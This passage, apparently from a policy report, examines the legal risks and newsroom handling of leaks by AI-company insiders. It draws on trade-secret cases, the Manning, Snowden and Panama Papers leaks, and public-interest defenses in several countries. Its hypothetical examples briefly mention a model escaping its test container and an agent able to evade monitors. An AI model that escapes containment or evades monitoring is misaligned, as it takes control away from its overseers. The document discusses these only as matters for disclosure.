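Civil cases are easier for a company to bring because it doesn't have to prove a plan to profit. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he copied secrets about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, he had recently sold about $7 million of its shares. Within days, a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

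Ding was trying to profit from Google's technology, and xAI accused Li of taking its secrets to a competitor. Neither man was a whistleblower or claimed that the files revealed a safety failure. The cases are still relevant because a company can compare any employee who copies files to Ding, and the comparison is more plausible if she has a job offer from a rival.

An insider who sends an incident log to an attorney general isn't trying to benefit anybody economically, so a prosecution for theft of trade secrets would be hard to win. Posting model weights or training methods online would be far riskier, because the espionage offense requires no profit motive and a prosecutor could argue that the leaker knew foreign governments would download the files.

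Ordinary theft laws can also apply. Ivonne Saavedra, a clerk for a New Jersey school board, sued it for discrimination, and her lawyer produced several hundred of the board's documents during the case. The board reported this to the county prosecutor. According to the prosecution, she had taken 367 confidential student records, 69 of them originals. A grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct.

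In *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (2015), a majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to dismiss the charges. They held that *Quinlan* limits what an employer may do to an employee but gives no immunity from prosecution. Saavedra could still argue at trial that she honestly believed she had a right to take the records. A private engineer who copied files and left the originals in place would be in a better position, because she couldn't commit official misconduct and wouldn't have deprived the company of anything. But Justice Barry Albin had a good point when he wrote in dissent that a reasonable person "will not know in advance the line separating lawful from unlawful conduct."

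### Why Facebook did not sue Frances Haugen

Frances Haugen copied far more than Niswander or Quinlan did, and Facebook never sued her. She was a product manager on a team that dealt with election misinformation. Before leaving in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages from the company's internal network, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Many other employees could open the same pages.

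Haugen's lawyers, from the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, alleging that Facebook had misled investors. They also gave Congress redacted copies of the documents. The Wall Street Journal began publishing its stories in September 2021, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee on October 5. Later that month, a group of other news organizations published articles based on the redacted copies.

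She did not try the official channels before going to the press. She had met the Journal's reporter, Jeff Horwitz, in December 2020, many months before the complaints. The trade-secret immunity could cover what she told the SEC in confidence, but not what she gave Horwitz.

Facebook probably had grounds to sue Haugen. A few days before she testified, its head of safety, Antigone Davis, told senators that the company would not retaliate against the whistleblower for speaking to Congress. That assurance did not cover disclosures to newspapers, and other considerations probably mattered more in Facebook's decision not to sue.

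If Facebook had sued Haugen, her lawyers could have demanded more documents and questioned executives under oath, as Musk's lawyers later did at OpenAI. Facebook would also have had to argue that its research on teenage girls' body image was a valuable commercial secret, while parents and senators were asking why it had kept the research secret. A suit would have looked like retaliation because she had reported to the SEC, which forbids companies to impede such reports, and it could not have made the documents secret again.

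These inferences suggest that Haugen was safe largely because suing her was a bad idea for Facebook. An AI company might sue if the files included a training method that a rival could use, because it would have real commercial losses to claim and the public might well sympathize with it.

### A memo, 15 documents or 40,000 files

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco believes that her company lied in a published safety report by leaving out a test in which a model escaped its container. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk would violate SB 53, so she has a suspected violation to report. She worked on the test and had permission to open its files. She plans to give her evidence to a lawyer, who will pass it confidentially to the state attorney general.

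The table applies the courts' factors to three versions of that evidence.

| Factor | Memo from memory | 15 relevant documents | 40,000 unsorted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| How she got it | From her own work | Opened each one for her job | Copied whole folders without reading them |
| Who receives it | Lawyer, then attorney general | The same | The same |
| Relevance | All about the missing test | All about the missing test | About one file in 2,700 |
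| Other people's secrets | Few or none | Few, and her lawyer can redact them | Training code, personnel records, customers' data |
| Reason for taking it | To report the lie | To prove the lie | To search for evidence later |
| Company policy | Forbids sharing the information | Forbids removing the files | Forbids removing the files |
| Could she have preserved the evidence another way? | This is the other way | Partly, since nobody remembers a log word for word | Yes, by taking only the 15 |
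| Likely result | Safest | Defensible but uncertain | Probably unprotected, as in *Cafasso* |

Even the memo carries some risk, because information can be a trade secret whether or not it is on paper. But the immunity covers a confidential memo to an official just as it covers a file, and a judge who agreed with *Niswander* would approve of her choice.

The 15 documents are better evidence. If the company sued her over them under its NDA, she would have to explain why she needed each one. A well-founded fear that the logs might disappear would be a good reason. The immunity should protect her from a trade-secret claim over all 15. It doesn't limit the number of files, but she would struggle to show that she handed over 40,000 "solely" to report one missing test.

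A memo may still be enough for an attorney general, who can subpoena any log identified in it. The engineer then gets most of the benefit of the documents without taking any. This approach fails if the company destroys the log first, which is the best argument for copying a few pages.

A reporter can't subpoena documents, and would probably want to see them before publishing such a serious accusation. But if the whistleblower gave the same 15 documents to a newspaper, she would lose the federal immunity, and Judge Bashant's 2017 ruling suggests that California's federal courts would give her little protection. European courts have excused some leaks of company files to the press, but she could not rely on those rulings in San Francisco.

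She would also lose the immunity if the company had published the test result honestly and released the model anyway. Even if she thought the release reckless and her lawyer sent the same documents to the same attorney general, the company could sue her for disclosing its trade secrets, because she would not suspect it of breaking a law.

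## How much harm large leaks do, and how newsrooms try to prevent it

An editor could read the San Francisco engineer's 15 documents in a morning, but if she gave a newspaper 40,000 files, nobody would know what most of them contained, and any of them could include a password or a colleague's medical records. Opponents of mass leaks think this risk is reason enough to condemn them. As far as anyone knows, no AI insider has leaked a company's whole archive, so the best evidence on harm comes from the Manning and Snowden leaks. The US government spent years looking for damage from both and had a strong incentive to find it.

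### The Manning files

WikiLeaks published about 75,000 military reports from Afghanistan in July 2010, some of which named Afghans who had helped American forces. Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior US military officer, said WikiLeaks might already have the blood of a soldier or an Afghan family on its hands. A member of the Taliban told The New York Times that the group was studying the reports and would punish any spies.

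The Pentagon set up a task force to assess the damage. BuzzFeed News obtained the task force's final report, from June 2011, through a lawsuit and describes it in *Secret Government Report*. More than 20 agencies had reviewed over 740,000 pages line by line. They expected no "significant impact" on US operations in Afghanistan, but they thought the files could do "serious damage" to informants and the Afghan population, and that local people who had cooperated would probably suffer most.

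The task force's report is not enough to support BuzzFeed News's conclusion that the leaks did no real harm to American interests. Officials blacked out more than half of the report, and most of the readable findings are forecasts. The task force also finished before WikiLeaks published the full set of diplomatic cables without redactions that September, so it could not have known that release's effects.

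Robert Carr, the retired general who had led the task force, testified at Manning's sentencing in July 2013 that he had never heard of anyone being killed because the Afghan reports named them as a source, according to Courthouse News' *Military Fails to Link Leaks With Any Deaths*. Nextgov's *The Government Can't Connect a Single Death to Bradley Manning's Leaks* (2013) recounts that he had at first told the court about one death. But that claim came from the Taliban, and the man they said they had killed was not in the files.

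Carr said the files identified about 900 Afghans in some way, according to Our Weekly's *What's next Bradley Manning* (2013). If his team had traced all 900 and found that none had been killed because of the leak, the risk to each person would almost certainly have been below 1 in 300. But the team could not find some of them, and in a war it is often unclear why someone was killed, so the risk may have been higher.

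A leak can also seriously harm people without killing anyone. When the US asked Britain to extradite Assange, it said the leaks had put well over 100 people at risk and that about 50 had sought and received American help. It said some had fled their countries, some had lost jobs or had their assets frozen, and others had disappeared, although it could not prove that WikiLeaks caused the disappearances. A January 2021 judgment, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, records these claims, but the court did not test them because an extradition judge doesn't hold a trial.

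The best-documented victim is Argaw Ashine, an Ethiopian journalist. One of the unredacted cables named him and said he had a source inside the government. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Ethiopian journalist ID'd in WikiLeaks cable flees country* (2011) reported that police gave him 24 hours to identify the source and that he left the country. WikiLeaks called that report "misleading," according to *WikiLeaks and CPJ in dispute after journalist flees Ethiopia*.

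When Assange pleaded guilty in June 2024, the American judge noted that the government had identified no personal victim. The State Department still said he had put lives at risk, but gave reporters no examples, according to Reuters' *US calls Julian Assange actions dangerous even as judge notes no victims* (2024). The department said its staff had worked extraordinarily hard to get people out of danger before the cables came out.

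No public evidence has confirmed Mullen's warning, but the low toll may partly reflect the State Department's work. An AI company would find it harder to protect people after a leak if it didn't know which files were missing.

The government also became more secretive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Wikileaks Fallout* noted within days of the first cables' publication that agencies were sharing less information with each other. Defenders of confidentiality predict the same reaction at AI companies, and the Manning case supports that prediction.

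### The Snowden files

The House Intelligence Committee spent two years investigating Snowden. It published a three-page summary in September 2016 and a redacted version of its full report that December. The report says his disclosures caused "massive damage to national security" and gives examples, but officials blacked out every one.

To estimate the maximum possible damage, the Pentagon had reviewed all 1.5 million documents that officials believed Snowden had taken. It found 13 high-risk issues, eight of them about military capabilities. The committee warned that American troops would be at greater risk in a future war if Russia or China had the information. The press had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 of the documents, or less than 0.1%. The intelligence agencies had assessed only a small part of the collection.

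Even the 1.5 million figure is uncertain. Gellman, who received some of the files, argued in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* that intelligence chiefs had only guessed at the number. One said they assumed Snowden had taken everything he could reach. Gellman also found basic errors in the committee's account of Snowden's life. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) adds that the full report contains evidence against some claims in the committee's own summary. Two of The Intercept's founders had also received the files, so neither critic is neutral, but readers can check most of these objections.

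The cost estimates have a similar problem. Bloomberg's *Snowden Leaks Caused ‘Tremendous Damage,’ House Panel Says* (2016) reported the summary's claim that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars repairing the damage and would eventually spend billions. But according to the full report, no estimate existed for the intelligence agencies as a whole.

Gellman accepts that the leak did some damage. He and a colleague revealed that the NSA was secretly collecting data as it moved between Google's data centers. Google and other companies then encrypted those connections. The NSA probably lost a useful source of intelligence, although Google's customers may reasonably see the change as an improvement.

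Some of the damage may be real but impossible to describe in public without making it worse. The Defense Intelligence Agency called the scope of the compromised knowledge "staggering" in a December 2013 assessment and withheld nearly all the rest of the document. But a blacked-out page is weak evidence of harm, because officials also withhold harmless information. The ACLU's *Secrecy Without Sense* describes how the State Department censored parts of eleven cables that WikiLeaks had already published in full.

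| Kind of harm | Manning | Snowden |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in public | Ashine fled Ethiopia, and agencies shared less information | The NSA probably lost easy access to some companies' data |
| Claimed, but hard for outsiders to check | About 50 people needed American help, and some sources disappeared | Hundreds of millions of dollars spent on repairs |
| Kept secret | More than half of the Pentagon's report | The 13 high-risk issues and the examples of "massive damage" |

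Most of the committee's case concerns documents that no newspaper printed. That part of the case depends on whether a foreign government obtained them, and Snowden has said he took none to Russia. An AI engineer who kept 40,000 files at home would create the same kind of risk even if she never shared them, because a hostile state could break into her laptop. Careful editors can limit the harm from what they publish, but they can't limit the harm if someone steals the files.

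### From leaked files to published stories

The Panama Papers are the best example of newsrooms handling a huge archive well. An anonymous source gave the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung 11.5 million files from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. The newspaper shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), and more than 370 reporters worked on the files for about a year before the first stories appeared in April 2016.

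Reporters first authenticated the files, partly by comparing them with court records and company registers. This step matters even more for AI leaks, because a model could write thousands of convincing internal emails in an afternoon. Sometimes the company confirms that the documents are genuine, as Meta did with the chatbot rules.

Editors then apply a public-interest test, asking what readers need to know and who would be hurt if it were published. Owning an offshore company is usually legal, so the Panama Papers stories focused on politicians, their associates and suspected criminals, and most of the law firm's clients never appeared in an article.

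Reporters then ask the people in the story for comment. The people they ask can correct mistakes and may fix the problem, as Meta did before Reuters published. But a request for comment also gives a company time to hide evidence or look for the source, so reporters often don't ask until a story is nearly ready.

A government or company may also ask a newspaper to withhold information. Before the diplomatic cables came out in November 2010, New York Times editors met officials from seven government bodies at the State Department, according to emptywheel's *Unlike the Guardian, the NYT Told State Precisely What WikiLeaks Cables* (2011). The paper redacted the cables it planned to post and sent them to officials, who suggested further cuts. The Times accepted "some, but not all," according to an editors' note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *How It Came Together*.

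A newspaper should take these requests most seriously when officials can name a person or operation that a passage would endanger. In 2013 The Washington Post prepared a story on PRISM, an NSA program that collected data from nine internet companies. Gellman has said that officials asked the paper not to name the companies because the companies might stop cooperating if the public knew. The Post named them anyway because the public couldn't object to an arrangement it didn't know about.

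Newsrooms then redact the documents. The Times removed details of current operations and the names of citizens, activists and local officials who had spoken to American soldiers or diplomats. There is some evidence that this works. The Committee to Protect Journalists reviewed the cables that WikiLeaks and its partners released in 2010 and found about a dozen that mentioned journalists, most with the names already removed. WikiLeaks redacted three more when the committee pointed them out. The committee did not confirm that a cable had got a journalist into trouble until after the unredacted release in 2011. That release was also much larger, so the comparison isn't exact.

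Small details in a leaked document can reveal more than an editor expects. In *Estimating the Severity of the WikiLeaks U.S. Diplomatic Cables Disclosure*, Gill and Spirling (2015) used the serial numbers on the leaked cables to estimate that they were only about 5% of all the cables from the period. An AI company's incident report numbered 412 would similarly suggest at least 411 others. The public might well want to know that, but an editor should notice the number before printing the page.

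Redaction also works only if everyone who knows the secret keeps it. In March 2014, the Post reported that the NSA was recording every phone call in a foreign country, but did not name the country. Two months later, The Intercept named the Bahamas and withheld the name of a second country because it feared violence there. WikiLeaks announced within days that the second country was Afghanistan.

Newspapers usually publish a large leak in stages, which gives them time to check each story and lets them test an official denial against documents they haven't yet printed. ICIJ never published the full Panama Papers archive. In May 2016 it put online a searchable list of more than 200,000 offshore companies and the people connected to them, but left out emails, bank records and passports. Iceland's prime minister had already stepped down over the first stories. By 2019, governments had recovered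 more than $1.2 billion in taxes and penalties, according to ICIJ.

WikiLeaks criticized ICIJ for holding back the rest of the documents, but the Panama Papers are strong evidence that a huge leak can have large effects without anyone posting all of it online. The main drawback of this approach for AI leaks is the delay, because a year of careful reporting would be far too slow if the leak concerned an agent that was about to go on sale.

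Finally, a newsroom has to protect its source throughout. The journalists who received the Panama Papers say they never learned who their source was, so no court could make them reveal the name.

### Three newsroom failures

The unredacted cables first got out by accident. By early 2011, copies of an encrypted file containing all of them were circulating online, though few people knew what it was. Two Guardian journalists then printed the password in a book. The Guardian said it had understood the password to be temporary. In August, people began to connect the password to the file. Stöcker, in *Leak at WikiLeaks*, blamed a series of blunders by WikiLeaks and its supporters, though he was writing for Der Spiegel, one of the project's partners.

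WikiLeaks then published all the cables unredacted on September 2, and all five of its newspaper partners condemned the decision. Assange's lawyers later told the extradition court that he had tried to warn the White House, according to the BBC's *Julian Assange 'phoned White House to warn of risk to lives'*. Prosecutors replied that he hadn't needed to post the cables on a popular, searchable website. The prosecutors had the better argument. A determined spy could already have found the file, but a searchable website made it much easier for a local police officer to find one journalist's name. The partners' months of redaction could not protect anyone once a complete copy was public.

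The second failure was smaller. In January 2014, The New York Times posted a Snowden document about how the NSA and its British counterpart collected data from phone apps. Black boxes covered some words on the page, but the text remained in the file, so readers could recover an NSA employee's name and a detail about an intelligence target. The Times blamed a production error and replaced the document. Its editors had chosen the right details to hide, but nobody had checked that the redactions worked.

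The third failure hurt the source. In May 2017, Reality Winner, a 25-year-old NSA contractor, mailed The Intercept a classified report on Russian attempts to hack local election officials and a supplier of US voting software. A reporter gave the government a copy to check whether it was genuine. The FBI arrested Winner on June 3, two days before the story appeared. She pleaded guilty, and in August 2018 a court sentenced her to five years and three months, then the longest federal sentence for leaking to the media.

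The Intercept's editor acknowledged that its handling of the document fell short of its own standards. Investigators had other evidence against Winner, so they might have caught her anyway. But the case shows that checking whether a document is genuine can put the person who supplied it at risk. That risk is especially high at an AI company, where only a few people may have seen a particular test result. A newsroom can often confirm what a document says without handing over a copy.

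### Which AI documents are dangerous to publish

The main danger in the Manning files came from people's names. An AI company's files contain fewer informants' names and much more technical information that someone could misuse. The table ranks six kinds of information roughly by how dangerous they would be if a newspaper printed them in full.

| Information | Main danger | What a newspaper could usually print |
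|---|---|---|
| Policy memos | Embarrassment, or harassment of named staff | Nearly everything except junior employees' names |
| Incident reports | Passwords, customer data or a flaw that still exists | Dates, warnings and who decided what |
| Evaluation results | Test prompts that show people how to misuse the model | The score, what the test measured and what the company did about it |
| Security designs | Help for thieves until the company rebuilds its defenses | That an audit found a serious weakness, but not where |
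| Vulnerabilities | An attack within hours | That a flaw exists, and details only after a fix |
| Model weights | Permanent loss of control over the model | Nothing from the files themselves |

Reuters could report Meta's chatbot rules, a policy memo, in detail without helping anyone hurt a child. OpenAI's July transcripts contain both incident records and vulnerabilities, so an editor would have to decide passage by passage what to publish.

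The danger from some leaks also fades with time, because a company can replace a stolen password in minutes and fix most software flaws within weeks. But it can't recall model weights. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. The leak did little obvious harm, and Meta released the next version openly that summer. Leaking a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own could do much more harm.

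Most of what the public needs to know is in the safer rows. A newspaper can report that executives ignored two warnings about monitoring without explaining how an agent could evade the monitors. Evaluation results are the hardest to handle, because a terrorist can learn which model to try from the same short statement that warns the public, such as "the model can help design a dangerous virus." But the test prompts are usually much more dangerous than the conclusion.

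### Anthropic's exposed files

In March 2026, the magazine Fortune faced many of the same decisions as a newsroom that receives a leak, although no insider had leaked anything. Anyone with some technical knowledge could find close to 3,000 unpublished files from the system that runs Anthropic's website. The company blamed human error.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reports that Fortune asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to review the material. The magazine told Anthropic about the problem and published its articles that night, after the company had closed off access. If Fortune had published before that, any reader could have searched for the remaining files.

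The most important document was a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic considered the model far ahead of any other at cyberattacks and planned to give defenders early access. The company confirmed it was testing a new model. Publishing this was reasonable because a warning that such models are coming is useful to anyone who runs a computer network, and the draft apparently didn't explain how to carry out an attack.

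Fortune also reported on a private retreat for European chief executives, which the public had less need to know about. The magazine mentioned an image whose title referred to an employee's "parental leave" but did not name the employee.

Fortune had an easy case in two respects. It had no source to protect, and the files were mostly drafts that Anthropic had meant to publish or had discarded. Anthropic said the files had nothing to do with its AI systems or security architecture. Pauwels didn't have to decide whether a leaked test result would help someone build a weapon.

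### Can reporters judge technical dangers?

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or explain their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The news site The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

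Suppose an insider had sent a reporter the full mathematics a month earlier. The reporter could not have judged how dangerous it was, and very few mathematicians could have done so quickly. Each expert she consulted would have learned how the attack worked. She could have asked an AI model, but the two companies in the story own the most capable ones.

Even a vague description might be risky, because someone with a strong AI model might work out the rest from an algorithm's name and a rough idea of the method. Nolan notes that AI coding tools already make it much easier to search large collections of exposed files for patterns. Editors should therefore assume that a hostile reader can connect a redacted document to everything else that is public.

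But the reporter could have written an important story without the mathematics. If the companies had found the weaknesses in June and told nobody until December, the six-month delay would have been the scandal. To report it, she would have needed to learn when they found the weaknesses, whom they told and whether anyone had objected to waiting, all of which reporters are good at finding out.

Reporters can therefore handle policy memos and most incident timelines on their own, but they need to consult outside experts before publishing evaluation details, security designs or vulnerabilities. Such experts are hard to find because many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies or, like METR's staff, need the companies' permission to do their work. Newsrooms should recruit university specialists in computer security and biology before a leak arrives, and ask them to declare any ties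 to the companies.

The company is usually the best-informed expert, but it has an interest in saying that everything is dangerous. A newspaper can ask it to point to the exact sentence it wants removed and explain what someone could do with it, much as the Times invited officials to object to the cables. An independent specialist could then judge the explanation without reading all 40,000 files.

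## Whether a court should excuse a leak made in the public interest

If prosecutors charge the source of a leak or the company sues her, a court decides whether to hold her legally responsible. In some countries the court can consider whether the public gained more than it lost, while in others it can consider only whether she broke the rules.

A whistleblower statute sets its conditions in advance. An engineer in New York can read section 740, see that it protects a report to a public body about a substantial and specific danger, and have a fair idea of whether she is protected before she acts. With a public-interest defense, a court weighs the benefit of the leak against the harm only after she has leaked. The defense can cover cases no legislature foresaw, but no lawyer can promise her beforehand that she will win, and winning doesn't necessarily get her job back.

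### Leaks of state secrets

Most of the argument so far has been about laws protecting government secrets. Those laws apply to AI insiders only if they handle classified material, as some do on defense contracts, but the laws show how much the design of a public-interest defense matters.

Canada added a public interest defense to its secrecy law in 2001. Section 15 of the Government of Canada's *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act* (2019) can excuse people who are permanently bound to secrecy. Principle 43 of the *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), usually called the Tshwane Principles, would give every public employee a defense. The principles are recommendations by civil society groups and experts and have no legal force. In September 2020, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a third version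 in *Protection of Official Data*.

| | Canada, section 15 | Tshwane, Principle 43 | Law Commission proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leak may reveal | A crime by someone acting for the government | Anything whose public value outweighs the harm | For Parliament to define |
| Earlier reports to officials | Required, with one exception | One factor among five | Not settled, but officials would get a new commissioner to report to |
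| Who has to prove the defense | The leaker | Not specified | The leaker |
| Reasonable but mistaken belief that the leak served the public | Counts in the leaker's favor | Counts in the leaker's favor | Not enough |

Canada's version is very narrow. It covers only leaks that expose a crime, and before leaking, an official must take the concern and all the relevant information to the head of their department, or to a senior Justice Department official if that isn't practical. If no answer comes within a reasonable time, they must go to the agency that reviews Canada's intelligence work and wait again. A judge may weigh the public interest only after these steps. The law waives the steps if the leak was necessary to prevent death or grievous bodily harm, but the leak must still expose a crime. An official who found that a lawful program was likely to kill people would therefore have no defense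 under section 15.

Principle 43 covers leaks about lawful conduct too, and it treats earlier reports as evidence of good judgment but doesn't require them. The judge would also consider whether the leaker disclosed more than necessary, how much harm the leak did and whether there was an emergency. This approach is fairer to someone who had good reason to skip a useless channel, but it makes the outcome harder to predict.

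Britain does not allow intelligence officers a public-interest defense for leaks. David Shayler left MI5 in 1996 and gave The Mail on Sunday documents classified as high as Top Secret. Prosecutors alleged that the paper had paid him a substantial sum. After three years in France, he came home and said he wanted "a jury of 12 of my fellow citizens" to judge him, according to *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002). In that case, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that neither the Official Secrets Act 1989 nor human rights law allowed him a public-interest defense. The Lords reasoned that he could have asked the government for permission to disclose his accusations against its own security service, and challenged a refusal in court. A jury convicted him in November 2002.

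Under the Law Commission's (2020) proposal, a court could excuse a leaker who proved both that it was in the public interest for the recipient to have the information and that the manner of the disclosure was in the public interest. Someone who revealed a real scandal could fail on the manner of disclosure if they also released thousands of irrelevant documents. Officials could also report wrongdoing to an independent commissioner with the power to compel cooperation. In return, officials would be easier to convict, since prosecutors would no longer have to prove that a leak did damage. The Law Commission also suggested that Parliament consider longer sentences for the worst leaks.

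Parliament has not adopted a public interest defense. The National Security Act 2023 replaced Britain's older spying laws without adding one, and it left the Official Secrets Act 1989 in force. The 2023 Act also made it a crime to take or disclose trade secrets on behalf of a foreign power or to benefit one. That could apply to someone who sold a London lab's model weights to a foreign government, but it should not apply to an ordinary leak to a newspaper.

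In Australia, the army lawyer David McBride took 235 military documents, 207 of them secret or cabinet papers, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Urgent law reform needed as former army lawyer and whistleblower loses appeal*. He wanted to argue that his military oath gave him a duty to act in the public interest. The trial judge rejected this argument, McBride pleaded guilty, and in 2024 he received five years and eight months in prison. He lost his appeal in May 2025, and the High Court of Australia ended the case that October by refusing to hear a further appeal (*McBride v The King*, 2025).

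McBride's documents became the basis for a television series on alleged war crimes by Australian soldiers. Euronews (2025) reports that this was against his wishes. He had thought commanders were investigating soldiers too aggressively. A defense based on what the public learned might have helped him more than one based on what he meant to reveal.

American judges generally do not let juries consider whether a leak served the public interest. Daniel Hale, a former NSA analyst, gave The Intercept classified documents about drone strikes. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2019) reported that prosecutors asked the judge to exclude his motives because they would turn the trial into "an inquest of U.S. military and intelligence procedures." The judge ruled out a public-interest defense, and Hale then pleaded guilty, according to Techdirt's *Whistleblower Daniel Hale Sentenced To 45 Months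 In Prison* (2021).

Daniel Ellsberg had met the same obstacle in 1973. When his lawyer asked him in court why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, the judge ruled the question immaterial. The lawyer protested that he had never heard of a defendant who couldn't tell the jury why he had acted, but the judge stood by his ruling.

Public benefit can still come up at sentencing. In Hale's case, a brief described by the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the court to weigh any harm against the documents' value to public debate. Considering public benefit at sentencing is a poor substitute for a defense, because it can reduce the punishment only after a conviction. Hale's 45-month sentence was the fourth-longest under the Espionage Act at the time, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (*Daniel Hale sentenced to 45 months in leak prosecution*).

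### Company secrets in Europe

Most AI insiders hold company secrets, not state secrets, and European law treats leaks of company secrets much more leniently. Article 5 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to dismiss a company's trade-secret claim in several situations, including when the leaker was exercising freedom of expression, which includes freedom of the press, or was revealing "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest.

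A disclosure can therefore qualify even if the company broke no law. Article 5 also covers how the person acquired the secret. It doesn't limit who may receive the secret, whereas the American trade-secret immunity covers only confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers. But Article 5 applies only to civil claims over trade secrets, so it would not stop a prosecution for theft.

A leaker facing prosecution can turn to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression in 46 countries, including Britain. The leading early case, *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), concerned a press officer at the Moldovan prosecutor's office. He lost his job for giving a newspaper two letters that suggested politicians were putting pressure on prosecutors. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for him and set out six criteria:

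1. Whether the leaker had another effective channel.
2. How strong the public interest in the information was.
3. Whether the information was authentic, and how carefully the leaker had checked it.
4. How much harm the disclosure did.
5. Whether the leaker acted in good faith, and not for money or out of a grudge.
6. How severe the punishment was.

No criterion automatically outranks the others. The court considers each of them and then judges the case as a whole.

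### Sixteen documents and 45,000 pages

The most important test of these criteria was the LuxLeaks affair, which involved the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. PwC had obtained very favorable tax agreements for multinational companies. The affair began when Antoine Deltour, an auditor there, copied 45,000 pages, including 20,000 pages of tax documents, the day before he left the firm in October 2010 (Voorhoof, 2023, *Halet v Luxembourg*). He gave them to a journalist the following summer, and a French television program used them in May 2012.

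Raphaël Halet, who also worked at PwC, saw the program and offered the journalist more documents. He handed over only 14 tax returns and two covering letters. PwC dismissed him and limited its claim against him to one symbolic euro, but obtained the right to register a €10 million mortgage on his assets.

The Luxembourg courts eventually acquitted Deltour over the tax documents but fined Halet €1,000. They thought Deltour had started the public debate, while Halet had added nothing essential or new to it. Halet also lost his first case at the European Court of Human Rights, but its Grand Chamber reversed that result by twelve votes to five in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023).

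The judges accepted that Halet could go straight to the media. The tax arrangements were legal and were PwC's normal business, so complaining to a manager would have been pointless. Nobody disputed that the documents were authentic or that he had acted in good faith.

The harder questions were about public interest and harm. The judges decided that a leak doesn't have to reveal something new, because a public debate can continue for years and it may take several warnings before anyone acts. They also thought the tax returns were useful because ordinary taxpayers could understand them. According to Halet, papers attached to one group's returns showed that its annual general meetings in Luxembourg lasted one minute on average.

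The court then made the harm criterion stricter for leakers by requiring judges to count harm to everyone affected, as well as to the employer. In this case that included harm to PwC's clients and to the public's interest in preventing theft and protecting professional secrecy. PwC's reputation had suffered, but its turnover had grown after a difficult year and there was no sign of lasting damage. The judges decided that the public interest in the leaked information outweighed all the harm combined. Because Halet had also lost his job, they found even a small fine disproportionate. The court awarded him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs.

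Deltour took far more documents than Halet, yet he won years earlier and without having to go to Strasbourg. The number of pages therefore mattered less than what they added to the debate. He had also taken some internal training documents that were irrelevant to that debate, and his conviction for taking them stood, although the court suspended the pronouncement of his sentence.

The Luxembourg courts at first excused Deltour for handing over the tax documents but not for copying them, because he hadn't yet decided to publish when he made the copies. The country's highest court overturned this, reasoning that the protection would be worthless if it covered only part of what a whistleblower does. The ruling would matter to an AI tester who copies a file because she fears the company will delete it, and decides only months later to contact a reporter.

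Four of the dissenting judges in Halet's case complained that the majority had made the law too vague. The majority had said that a leak might sometimes be justified even if it revealed something lawful that merely sparked public controversy. The dissenters replied that almost anything could meet that description, including a politician's bank balance. Their objection was reasonable, although Halet probably didn't need such a broad rule, because the tax practices were easy to describe as legal but reprehensible.

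### Why American publishers are safer than their sources

A leaker in the United States can't use any of these rules, but a newspaper that prints the leak has strong protection. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to let the government block publication. It did not rule out prosecuting a newspaper afterwards, and several justices suggested that the government might be able to.

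*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) dealt with punishment after publication. Someone illegally recorded a phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, in which one talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. Frederick Vopper, a radio host, broadcast the recording. The Supreme Court held that he could not be liable because the recording was authentic, it concerned a matter of public importance, and he had played no part in making it.

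*Bartnicki* would probably protect a newspaper that received a test result an AI company had concealed, as long as the newspaper had not helped the source take it. The newspaper would have less protection if a reporter had told the source which folders to copy. The justices expressly left open whether the same rule would apply to trade secrets. A test showing that a product is dangerous is clearly important to the public, but a company would have a stronger case against a newspaper that printed its training method.

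This arrangement lets editors publish what the public needs to know while the law still discourages people from taking files. But it puts nearly all the legal risk on the source, who usually has less money and no legal department. Luxembourg's courts came closer to treating the two alike. They acquitted the LuxLeaks journalist as well, finding that he had practiced responsible journalism.

### Would a defense encourage reckless leaks?

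Opponents worry that every leaker would claim to have served the public, and that the defense would encourage leaks by people who would otherwise have kept quiet. If a court later rejected the defense, the secret would still be out. Canada has had a public-interest defense since 2001 without any obvious large number of leaks, but its conditions are so strict that this is weak evidence about what a broader defense would do.

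Supporters reply that having no defense also deters people whose leaks would be justified. They are right, but a vague defense can deter those people too, without stopping reckless leaks. Suppose a careful engineer asks a lawyer about leaking a buried test result and hears that she has a 70% chance of winning. She has children and a mortgage, so a 30% chance of conviction is enough to keep her quiet. A careless colleague with a much worse case never asks a lawyer and posts the whole archive.

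A defense therefore works best alongside a clear statute. The statute can protect ordinary reports, so that a careful engineer knows before she makes one that she is protected. Courts can then reserve the defense for unusual cases, such as a serious danger that the statute doesn't cover.

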